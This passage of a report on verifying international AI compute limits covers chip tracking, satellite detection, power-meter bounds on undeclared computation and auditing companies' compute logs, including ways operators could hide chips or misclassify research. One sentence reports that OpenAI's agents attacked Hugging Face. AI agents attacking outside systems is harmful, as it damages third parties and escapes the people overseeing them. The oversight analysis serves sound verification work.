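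The result covers all the computing the customer did, so it is an upper limit on any single training run, provided the assumed utilisation is right. At 100% utilisation, the same rental would allow 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Providers can narrow the range with measurements from the chips.

The method's big advantage is that the provider doesn't have to look at the customer's code or data. But each provider knows only about its own part of a customer's computing, so a regulator has to add up reports from all of them. This is manageable for the largest models because few providers have enough chips to supply a significant share of the computing. Google and other companies that supply computing to their own AI laboratories don't send them an ordinary bill, and Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal supply. They also warn that if only one country imposed such duties, customers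 might move to providers elsewhere.

### Visiting known sites

On a site visit, inspectors can compare the machines in the building with the declaration without examining every chip. If 5% of the declared chips are missing, a random sample of 60 declared serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, that chance falls to 45%, and inspectors would need a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95%.

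Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective but too costly for routine use. They also describe a 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly used non-working replicas to stand in for the missing servers. Because a replica can look like a real server, inspectors have to test that the machines run.

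Between visits, a verifier can check a chip's location over the internet. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a message that only this chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. The check costs little, but it works only once the chip is installed and connected. It also depends on the chip's security features, since anyone who copied its secret key could answer from another machine.

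### Finding undeclared sites

Analysts who search for data centres in satellite images look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of AI data centres describes how to then estimate the number of chips. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans to work out how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. They divide that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment.

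Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The method can also produce large errors, as when Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

Power is also an imprecise guide to the number of chips. Epoch AI lists 1,037 MW of computing equipment at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, and 946 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Yet Colossus 2 has more computing power, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle, because the two sites use different chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that New Carlisle, the largest known site by power, also lacks the external cooling equipment that analysts usually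 look for.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 MW and may fail below that. That much power can run about 6,500 H100s, or B200s with the combined speed of about 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 0.1 MW the data centre fits into a shipping container.

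The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, as the two authors acknowledge. It comes from one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a whole country, where the classifier might wrongly flag many factories and warehouses. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

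### How much of the world's compute has a known address

Epoch AI's catalogue shows how much of the world's AI computing capacity a small team can track with satellite images, permits and company statements. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten still use the 15% figure, but the catalogue has since grown to 96 sites. Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

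The rapid growth suggests that the original 15% mostly reflected how many sites Epoch AI had studied by then, rather than how much compute can be found. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, and it acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute.

We also can't tell from the 46% how well the same methods would find a site that someone was hiding, because companies announced many of these data centres themselves and applied for permits to build them. Even at a well-documented site, Epoch AI often cannot find out which AI company uses the chips or how many it uses.

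### Reports by insiders

People who work at a hidden site know about it even if its chillers are small. Baker and colleagues recommend learning from them through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes are among the easiest checks to introduce because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues want these programmes to be confidential and narrow in scope, so that employees report violations to the verifier without publishing trade secrets.

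Whether insiders report a secret site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance of at least one report that year, but if 20 know, the chance is 18%. An operator who chooses loyal staff, or frightens them, can lower these chances further. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a small site doesn't exist.

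Interviews have a similar weakness because they depend on catching people in a lie or contradiction. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to share it.

### Why finding hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored sites, and finding hidden chips that already exist. They argue that as better training methods force the regulator to lower the limit, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become impossible.

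They reason that a lower limit makes little difference to an inspector who already has access to every monitored chip and can, as a last resort, cut the power to the building. Tracking new chips also remains possible, because they all come from the same few factories, and governments could halt production if tracking broke down. But a lower limit means smaller sites matter, and these are harder to recognise and far more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Spreading work over many small sites makes it harder to detect for the same reason.

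The table shows how this affects a limit on single training runs, based on the earlier result that 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days.

| Limit on a training run | Time for 100,000 H100s to reach it | Time for 10,000 | Time for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 10 months | 8 years | 82 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 30 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 30 days | 10 months |
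| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 3 days | 30 days |

Four international agreements proposed in 2025 would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the lowest limit within a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 would be almost useless for exceeding the highest.

A cap on the share of compute that goes to research is much less sensitive to small hidden sites. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a company with that many hid another 10,000 and used them all for research, its true research share would rise from 19% to 19.5%.

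Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking depends partly on their assumption that the verifier has permanent access to every monitored chip and every factory, but little help in finding hidden chips. Baker and colleagues are less confident about the monitored chips, and expect that operators can get around monitoring devices until researchers solve several technical problems. At today's high limits, where only very large sites matter, keeping known chips within the rules may well be harder than finding hidden ones.

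Once a verifier tracks every new chip, the stock of hidden chips can no longer grow, and the verifier only has to search for chips sold before tracking began. Each year without tracking adds to the chips it may have to find.

### A company at home and a rival abroad

A domestic regulator with the right legal powers can combine all these sources. It can demand contracts from the company, delivery lists from Nvidia and bills from cloud providers, send inspectors into buildings, protect employees who come forward, and punish false declarations. The spending is also hard to hide, because at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the computing equipment for even a 10 MW site costs about $380 million, which a company with audited accounts would have to explain. Checking is hardest abroad, where American companies own or rent many data centres and a foreign landlord may not have to answer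 an American regulator.

A state checking a rival has far less information. Unless an agreement gives it more, it has satellite images, trade figures, estimates of chip sales and its own intelligence agencies. It needs permission to fly aircraft over the rival's territory, and the rival's utilities won't hand over their customers' electricity records. The rival government can also pay for a site in secret and punish anyone who talks about it.

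Koopmanschap and Barten believe that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their only upper bound that looks firm is the roughly one million chips that nobody has traced, which together have nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, though no public source shows by how much. On the public evidence, a state that agreed to a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run would have to accept that its rival might have enough hidden chips to reach that limit in a month.

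## Inferring the amount of computing from electricity use

Once a verifier knows where a company's chips are, the cheapest way to monitor them is to read the electricity meter. Almost every data centre already has one, and reading it doesn't expose any code or data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested comparing the energy use of known data centres with the levels their operators report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates site power as a coarse proxy for compute that a verifier could use now.

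An electricity meter directly measures the quantity that an energy ceiling limits. To check a ceiling on computing, the verifier has to convert energy into operations, and the same amount of energy can power very different amounts of computing.

### Checking an energy ceiling

Common accuracy classes for billing meters are 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). The site with 100,000 H100s in the first worked example used about 110,000 MWh in a month. A 0.5% meter could be wrong by 550 MWh, or roughly what 500 of those chips use in that time. Even with that error, the reading would still show that the site had exceeded a monthly ceiling of 100,000 MWh. Meters can also be more accurate than their class requires. Two 0.5% meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech agreed to within about 0.02% of the load.

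The greater risk is electricity that bypasses the meter. A meter on the grid connection doesn't measure power from gas turbines or backup generators on the site, so each of these needs its own meter. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting the site for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output. They would put the meters in tamper-evident cases. Inspectors would read them on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The operator could examine a random sample of the meters to check that they had no unauthorised functions.

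A verifier can also compare meters with each other. The electricity entering a section of the grid equals the electricity leaving it plus small losses, so a larger gap between the readings points to an unmetered branch. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this method to detect theft by cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2010s. Parshall reports that the utility combined readings from about 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. The same comparison should work inside a data centre, between the main meter and the meters on each row of servers.

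### From watts to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much undeclared computing a power record can rule out. They start from a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes, such as power lost to current leaking through its circuits. Engineers measure the energy of one operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip that performs a trillion operations per second at 1 pJ each uses one watt for those operations.

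Suppose an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, draws 300 watts, of which 80 are overhead. The other 220 watts can power 200 trillion operations per second if each uses 1.10 picojoules (pJ), but only 100 trillion if each uses 2.19 pJ. Both energy figures are realistic for 16-bit arithmetic on this chip, and the meter shows 300 watts in either case.

The energy per operation varies because a chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Four things affect how much switching an operation needs and what each switch costs:

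- **Number format.** Multiplying long numbers involves more circuitry than multiplying short ones. On the A100, going from 8-bit to 32-bit arithmetic raised the energy per operation 13.5-fold.
- **The data.** If successive numbers are alike, few circuits switch. With everything else equal, the most expensive data cost 1.88 times as much as the cheapest.
- **Where the data come from.** Fetching numbers from distant memory takes more energy than reusing numbers already on the chip. This made a difference of only 4%, but the test reused each number so often that memory hardly mattered.
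- **Voltage.** Energy rises with the square of the voltage, which depends on the clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock and assumed a factor of about 1.5.

Memory could account for much more of the energy used in other work. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the energy that language models use on H100s, assumes 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ for each bit moved to or from the main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit number takes about as much energy as 360 operations. Writing answers for users, which depends heavily on memory, may therefore take far more energy per operation than multiplying large tables of numbers.

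Across all the formats and data in the A100 test, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ, a factor of 25. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared two ways of doing the same large multiplication on Nvidia's newer GB200. A method that combines many 16-bit multiplications drew more power than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but it finished in less than half the time and was about 40% more energy-efficient on average.

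Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside, partly because utilisation can be anything from below 1% to around 90%. A power reading might give the verifier only a "menu of options", with one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one for users.

### The largest amount a power record cannot exclude

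Kimpson and colleagues express this uncertainty as a single number, β (beta). It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could have done in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the machine could have done undeclared work equal to up to a tenth of its capacity without it showing in the energy total.

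The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier must confirm by another method, such as re-execution. The verifier then calculates the most energy the declared work could have needed and raises an alarm only if the reading is higher. A low reading is never suspicious, because undeclared work can only add energy.

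Undeclared work is therefore possible within two limits. One is energy. The declared work may have cost less than the verifier has to allow for, and the difference could have paid for something else:

energy limit = declared use × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation + overhead uncertainty ÷ (lowest energy per undeclared operation × peak speed)

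"Declared use" is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The amount of energy in doubt grows with the amount of declared work.

The other limit is the machine's capacity, since undeclared work also needs time on the chip:

capacity limit = (1 − declared use) × speed ratio

The speed ratio is the peak speed of the fastest format available for undeclared work divided by that of the declared format. The A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit, so the ratio is 2 if the declared work is 16-bit. β is the smaller of the two limits.

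Based on the A100 measurements, a declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, an undeclared one uses at least 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts.

- The declared work contributes (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 2.14, multiplied by declared use.
- The overhead contributes 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second). That is 41.2 ÷ 159, or 0.26.
- The energy limit is therefore 2.14 × declared use + 0.26.
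- The capacity limit is 2 × (1 − declared use).

| Declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is a β of 1.16, at 42% declared use. β can exceed one because it is measured against the machine's capacity in the declared 16-bit format, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast. The declared work leaves 58% of the time free, which is enough for 8-bit operations equal to 1.16 times the 16-bit capacity.

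Above 42% declared use, the capacity limit is the smaller of the two, and the verifier could calculate it from the chip's specification and the declaration, without a meter. In this worst-case analysis, the energy reading therefore tightens the limit only for machines that declare less than 42% use. That range still matters a good deal, because large training runs often achieve around 40% utilisation.

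### How the measurements were made

The numbers come from three experiments on one A100. In the first, Kimpson and colleagues measured the time and energy used by large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models, in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. They calculated the exact number of operations from the size of the matrices, then divided the energy by it to get the energy per operation. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ covers only the 16-bit combinations, because they assume the verifier has confirmed the declared format.

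The second experiment measured the overhead in five idle states. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, from a cold chip that had not started any program, and the highest was 96.2 watts, from a chip that had just finished heavy work. Allowing for a meter error of 5% in each direction widened the range to 59.8–101.0 watts, which is where the uncertainty of 41.2 watts comes from.

For the third, they ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second period and added undeclared work in steps. The energy rose almost linearly, by 0.53 pJ for each extra 8-bit operation, and they used the lower confidence limit of 0.51 pJ. They deliberately measured the energy added by each extra operation rather than the average energy per operation. The average would have been about 0.26 pJ higher because it includes idle power that the chip draws anyway, and using it would have made β look smaller than it is.

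If the undeclared work must also use 16-bit arithmetic, it uses at least 0.76 pJ per operation and loses its speed advantage. The worst case then falls to 0.66, at 34% declared use. Kimpson and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable when the concern is secret training of an advanced model, which would very probably use 16-bit arithmetic.

The formula may overstate how much undeclared work can go undetected, because it sets every unknown to the value that is worst for the verifier, and a real chip might never reach all those values at once. To test this, the three researchers compared pairs of runs with the same declared work and nearly the same total energy, where only one run in each pair contained undeclared work. At 21.6% declared use, the largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, compared with the 0.72 that the formula allows.

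The worst-case value for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is a problem for a verifier who has only an electricity meter, because the undeclared work in that run involved nearly twice as many operations as the declared work.

### What would bring the bound down to 0.059

A verifier who knows more than the total energy use can better estimate the amount of computing. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one at a time, so each row of the table also includes the conditions from the rows above it.

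| Added condition | What changes in the formula | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | Declared operations cost 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-executes declared work at the operator's known clock speed | The range for declared operations shrinks to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work resembles one of two tested AI workloads | The minimum cost of an undeclared operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
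| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses instead of allowing for the most it could have used. The remaining 0.05 pJ allows for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, but nobody has measured the gap between different types of chip. If that gap were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54 at this step instead of 0.34.

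If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, it doesn't know the operator's voltage either, and re-execution leaves β at about 1, hardly better than before. The chip could report its own clock speed, the site could fix the speed by policy, or an antenna beside the servers might detect it. None of these methods is ready for use against an operator who might cheat.

The third condition produces the largest proportional improvement, but it is an assumption about the undeclared work and gives the verifier no new evidence. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. To measure the energy used by useful work, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of a trained language model on real text in two configurations and found that its operations used about 2.5 and 3.2 pJ each. They don't claim that all useful work uses at least this much energy. If some uses less, the last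 two figures in the table are too low.

When β is 0.059, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. A trusted on-site sensor that measured the overhead directly would lower β to about 0.03. A tight bound therefore requires re-execution, a known clock speed and extra sensors, which is much more than an electricity meter.

### One chip in a laboratory

These figures apply to one chip model, released in 2020, running one version of its software on one cluster. The formula should work for other chips, but each would need its own measurements. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter built into the chip, which they could trust because it was their own experiment. A real verifier would have to use an external meter, which also measures the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supplies. Both add to the uncertainty about overhead and so raise β.

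Voltage might raise the worst-case figure of 1.16 further. The chip's clock speed stayed within 3% of its midpoint in the main test, so the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ leaves out most of the variation an operator could produce by changing the clock speed. However, the capacity limit uses Nvidia's published peak speeds, which the test programs did not reach. At the speeds they did reach, the worst case would be 0.91. The 1.16 figure is therefore a cautious upper limit for the test conditions, but may be too high or too low for a chip in service.

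A data centre holds thousands of chips behind shared power supplies and cooling, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work among them. Nobody has yet worked out a β for a whole site. As a rough illustration, 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak for 30 days could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the A100 figures carried over, a β of 1.16 would leave room for 3 × 10^26 undeclared operations. Even a β of 0.059 would leave room for 1.5 × 10^25, which is more than SB 27's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a large model.

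The bound also uses only the total energy over a period. Real chips cannot change their power arbitrarily, so a second-by-second record may narrow the range. The pattern of power draw can also help show what kind of work ran, which is a separate question. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines it for whole sites, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) examines it with a probe on a single chip.

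### Where a meter is useful

An energy reading is most convincing when it is too low for the computation in question, because a verifier can then rule the computation out even assuming the most efficient chips on the market. Parshall gives about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for an efficient liquid-cooled Nvidia server, before cooling. At that rate, a site that never draws more than 1 MW could power at most about 1,500 H100-equivalents, even if it needed no cooling. Running continuously at their 8-bit peak, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^25 operations in a year. A verifier could therefore conclude from the meter alone that the site did not complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP that year, provided it had no more efficient chips and used no format shorter than 8 bits. The same reasoning could not rule out such a run at a 150 MW site, which could perform as many operations in less than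 three days.

Larger amounts of computing need more power for longer. Parshall calculates that performing 10^27 FLOP within two years takes about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw enough electricity for a 32 MW load to make up less than a fifth of their use, and inspectors could visit all of them.

Grid measurements may also detect sites that satellites miss. A group of 16 H100s, including cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Parshall concludes that a group with its own meter would almost always stand out. Groups that share a meter with a larger business would not, so the verifier would have to send inspectors. If someone spread a run of 10^26 FLOP over about 130 such places, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding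 at least one within two years. Under less favourable assumptions, the number rises to nearly 7,000. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, it is between 24,000 and 40,000, comparable to the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections that the American safety regulator OSHA makes each year.

These estimates assume that every visit to the right place succeeds and that the verifier can trust the grid data, though a state checking a rival usually cannot. The estimates also leave out sites with their own power supply.

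Meters also work well for detecting heavy use of a site that its operator has declared idle. The idle A100 drew less than 100 watts, and Nvidia rates it at up to 400, so a hall of busy chips draws much more power than a hall of idle ones. Light use is harder to rule out. The first row of the β table shows that even with no declared work, the overhead uncertainty could hide undeclared work using up to 26% of the chip's capacity, or about 5% if each undeclared operation uses at least 2.53 pJ.

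Switching the chips off removes this uncertainty, because the correct reading is then zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this check as highly feasible and ready in under a year, as long as the verifier knows about any generators on the site. But unplugging a whole building also stops any hospital records or payment systems that run there. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a narrower version, in which the operator powers down only the chips whose work the verifier cannot confirm, and the verifier continuously checks that they stay off. To enforce a cap on total capacity, a regulator could similarly require the company to switch off the chips above the cap and meter them separately.

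Baker and colleagues suggest using electricity meters to count chip-hours for chips that are supposed to be running. A meter on each server's power supply can show when its chips are active, and the verifier doesn't need to know how many operations they perform. A few ordinary meters are enough for a whole site, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the electricity used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring every chip separately would be more precise, but might mean redesigning servers and installing millions of sensors. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside sensors are best suited to rules that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing, most likely in the early years of an agreement, when dangerous models still take a lot of compute to train.

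## Auditing a company's records of how it used its compute

A meter can show that a server was busy, but not who was using it or why, so an auditor checking a cap on capabilities research also needs the company's own records. Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal for verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) describes how a company could keep those records, publish a summary every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it.

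### What goes into the log

Every job on the company's chips gets an entry in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Marked if it feeds into training | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | – | Code and datasets | – | – | Jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
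| External inference | API key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | – |
| Internal inference | API key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | – | Work it monitors |

An API key is a code that identifies the account a program uses to call a model. The exceptions are for zero data retention, under which the company does not store what a user sends or receives.

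The links let an auditor compare entries. In the mock-up database, a customer's job processes 41 million tokens, and a misuse classifier's monitoring job also processes 41 million. If the second number were much larger, the auditor would ask what else the classifier had been used for.

Links also matter because AI agents now start research jobs themselves. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work took about 12% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes. There may be no engineer who can explain a job an agent started, so the auditor has to trace it back to that agent.

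### From the log to a published figure

The company converts all chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company estimates how much capacity was idle. If the classifier is one of the company's own models, the auditor should first test it on jobs that people have already sorted.

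The published report gives the allocation and explains how the company and the auditor arrived at it. It also lists discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and estimates the error rate. Larsen and Dean would first put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. They want to move it as soon as possible to a document in which a false statement has serious legal consequences, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect the move to prompt a lot of checking inside the company, because its chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not lying.

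### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents must use less than 20% of its compute for capabilities research, and it reports using 19% over a two-week period. The auditor has already confirmed the number of chips.

The auditor first compares the log with the inventory.

- 100,000 chips × 336 hours gives 33.6 million available chip-hours.
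- The log accounts for 31.0 million.
- The company says that chips stood idle for another 2.3 million.
- That leaves 0.3 million chip-hours, or 0.9% of the total, with no explanation.

Auditors need to check the hours recorded as idle separately, for example against power readings. If the company had secretly used half of them for research, the true research share would be 3.4 percentage points higher.

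The company has classified 6.4 million of the logged chip-hours as capabilities research and 24.6 million as other work. A company that wanted to understate its research would hide it among the other work, so the auditor samples only from there. A computer picks 400 of the 24.6 million chip-hours at random, and the auditor examines the job each one belongs to. This weights the sample by compute, so a job that used 10% of these hours will receive about 40 picks, though the auditor needs to examine it only once.

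The auditor decides that 12 of the 400 picks, or 3%, belong to jobs that should have counted as capabilities research. A simple 95% confidence interval for the error rate is

error rate ± 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ sample size)

which gives 3% ± 1.7 percentage points. Applying these rates to the 24.6 million chip-hours gives the corrected share.

| | Error rate | Misclassified chip-hours | Corrected research share |
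|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 1.3% | 0.33 million | 20.0% |
| Central estimate | 3.0% | 0.74 million | 21.2% |
| High end | 4.7% | 1.15 million | 22.5% |

The company has almost certainly exceeded its cap. If the 0.3 million unexplained chip-hours were also research, the high end would rise to 23.4%.

The margin of error on the corrected share is about 1.2 points either way. Halving it would take four times as many picks. If the auditor had sampled the whole log and estimated the research share directly, 400 picks would have given a margin of about 4 points, too wide to tell 19% from 21%.

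### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. It is valid only if the log is accurate and the auditor classifies every job correctly. If auditors recognise only half of the disguised research, the 3% they found implies a true figure of 6%, and the central estimate rises from 21.2% to 23.4%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

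Zero data retention creates a larger gap. If customers used 17 million chip-hours and 40% of that was under zero data retention, the auditor would have no transcripts for 6.8 million chip-hours, which is more than the company reported using for all its capabilities research.

Larsen and Dean conclude that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to misreport. They identify seven weak points, five of them between the chips and the database. The other two, which are among those that worry them most, come later, when the company decides what to count. A company could leave research done on outside compute out of its report, or classify capabilities research as something else. It could do either without anyone telling an outright lie, so Larsen and Dean would require companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

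In a supplement on robust auditing, Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under this pressure. They estimated this figure by argument rather than measuring it in a real audit. They published the proposal quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

A 6% error matters more under a tighter cap. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20% under a 20% cap might really be using 26%. Under the square-root rule from the earlier discussion of slowdowns, its research would then go about 14% faster than it would at the cap. With a 5% cap, the same error would let the company use 11%, and its research could go almost 50% faster.

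A company and its auditor could measure part of the error by planting mislabelled jobs in the log and counting how many the audit team recognised. A team that found 40 of 50 planted jobs would raise its estimated error rate by a quarter.

Even a small misclassification can matter if it involves the most valuable work. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training models to reason often improves them more per unit of compute than other work done after pretraining. At 40% utilisation, the 0.74 million misclassified chip-hours in the example come to about 10^24 FLOP, roughly what Barnett's trend implies for the median new training method in 2028.

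### What auditors have to see

An auditor who has only the log can check its arithmetic, but to judge whether a job labelled "safety" was safety research, the auditor has to read its code, see where the results went and talk to the people who ran it. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees. It thinks whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough if the government imposed harsh penalties, but considers auditors inside the company a better check.

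Anthropic has begun to allow something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in the company's offices on its equipment. The team's task is to assess risk, but Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor compute allocation, among other figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

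OpenAI allowed much less after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. If an auditor needs four hours to examine each job, three auditors could examine about 36 jobs in six working days. If 3% of jobs were misclassified, there would be a one-in-three chance that a sample of that size contained none of them.

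Goyal and colleagues also tested how far auditors can make up for limited access with more data or computing. For estimating whether small AI models treated two groups differently, more data and computing helped more than seeing inside the models. But access to the model's inner workings was decisive for detecting a developer passing off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another. They did not test audits of compute logs, though they suggest that the same approach could cover them. Their result fits the worked example, in which sampling more log entries doesn't help an auditor who can't tell what the jobs were for.

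### Keeping secrets while publishing a result

The access auditors need also exposes a company's trade secrets. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research, METR could still tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Redaction should be less of a problem for a compute audit because the main result is a few percentages. Readers do not need to see the code behind each job if they trust the auditor who read it. Percentages also do not reveal how many chips a company has. Still, Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, and a rival could learn a good deal from descriptions of 30 research projects.

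An audit can also expose customers' secrets, because the auditor has to confirm that external inference really serves outsiders and that their data are not used for training. Software could search the stored transcripts and show a person only the doubtful ones, with names removed. This would protect most customers, but the auditor would depend on the software to find the doubtful cases.

Anthropic described its redactions as protecting information that could speed up other developers. A leak by an auditor could therefore speed up the research that a cap is meant to slow, and the risk grows if the same firm audits several rivals. Using a separate team for each company would reduce that risk. Having auditors work on the company's equipment also makes it harder to carry data out, but it may let the company see which jobs they are examining.

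### Independence and the example of financial auditing

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR has shown that a reviewer with close access can still disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

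Companies have long hired and paid their own financial auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so the firm risked losing more than its audit fee if it challenged the accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, created a public board to inspect auditors, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Compute auditors have no comparable board. A regulator could make them less dependent on the companies they audit by choosing the auditor for each company and collecting the fee from the company.

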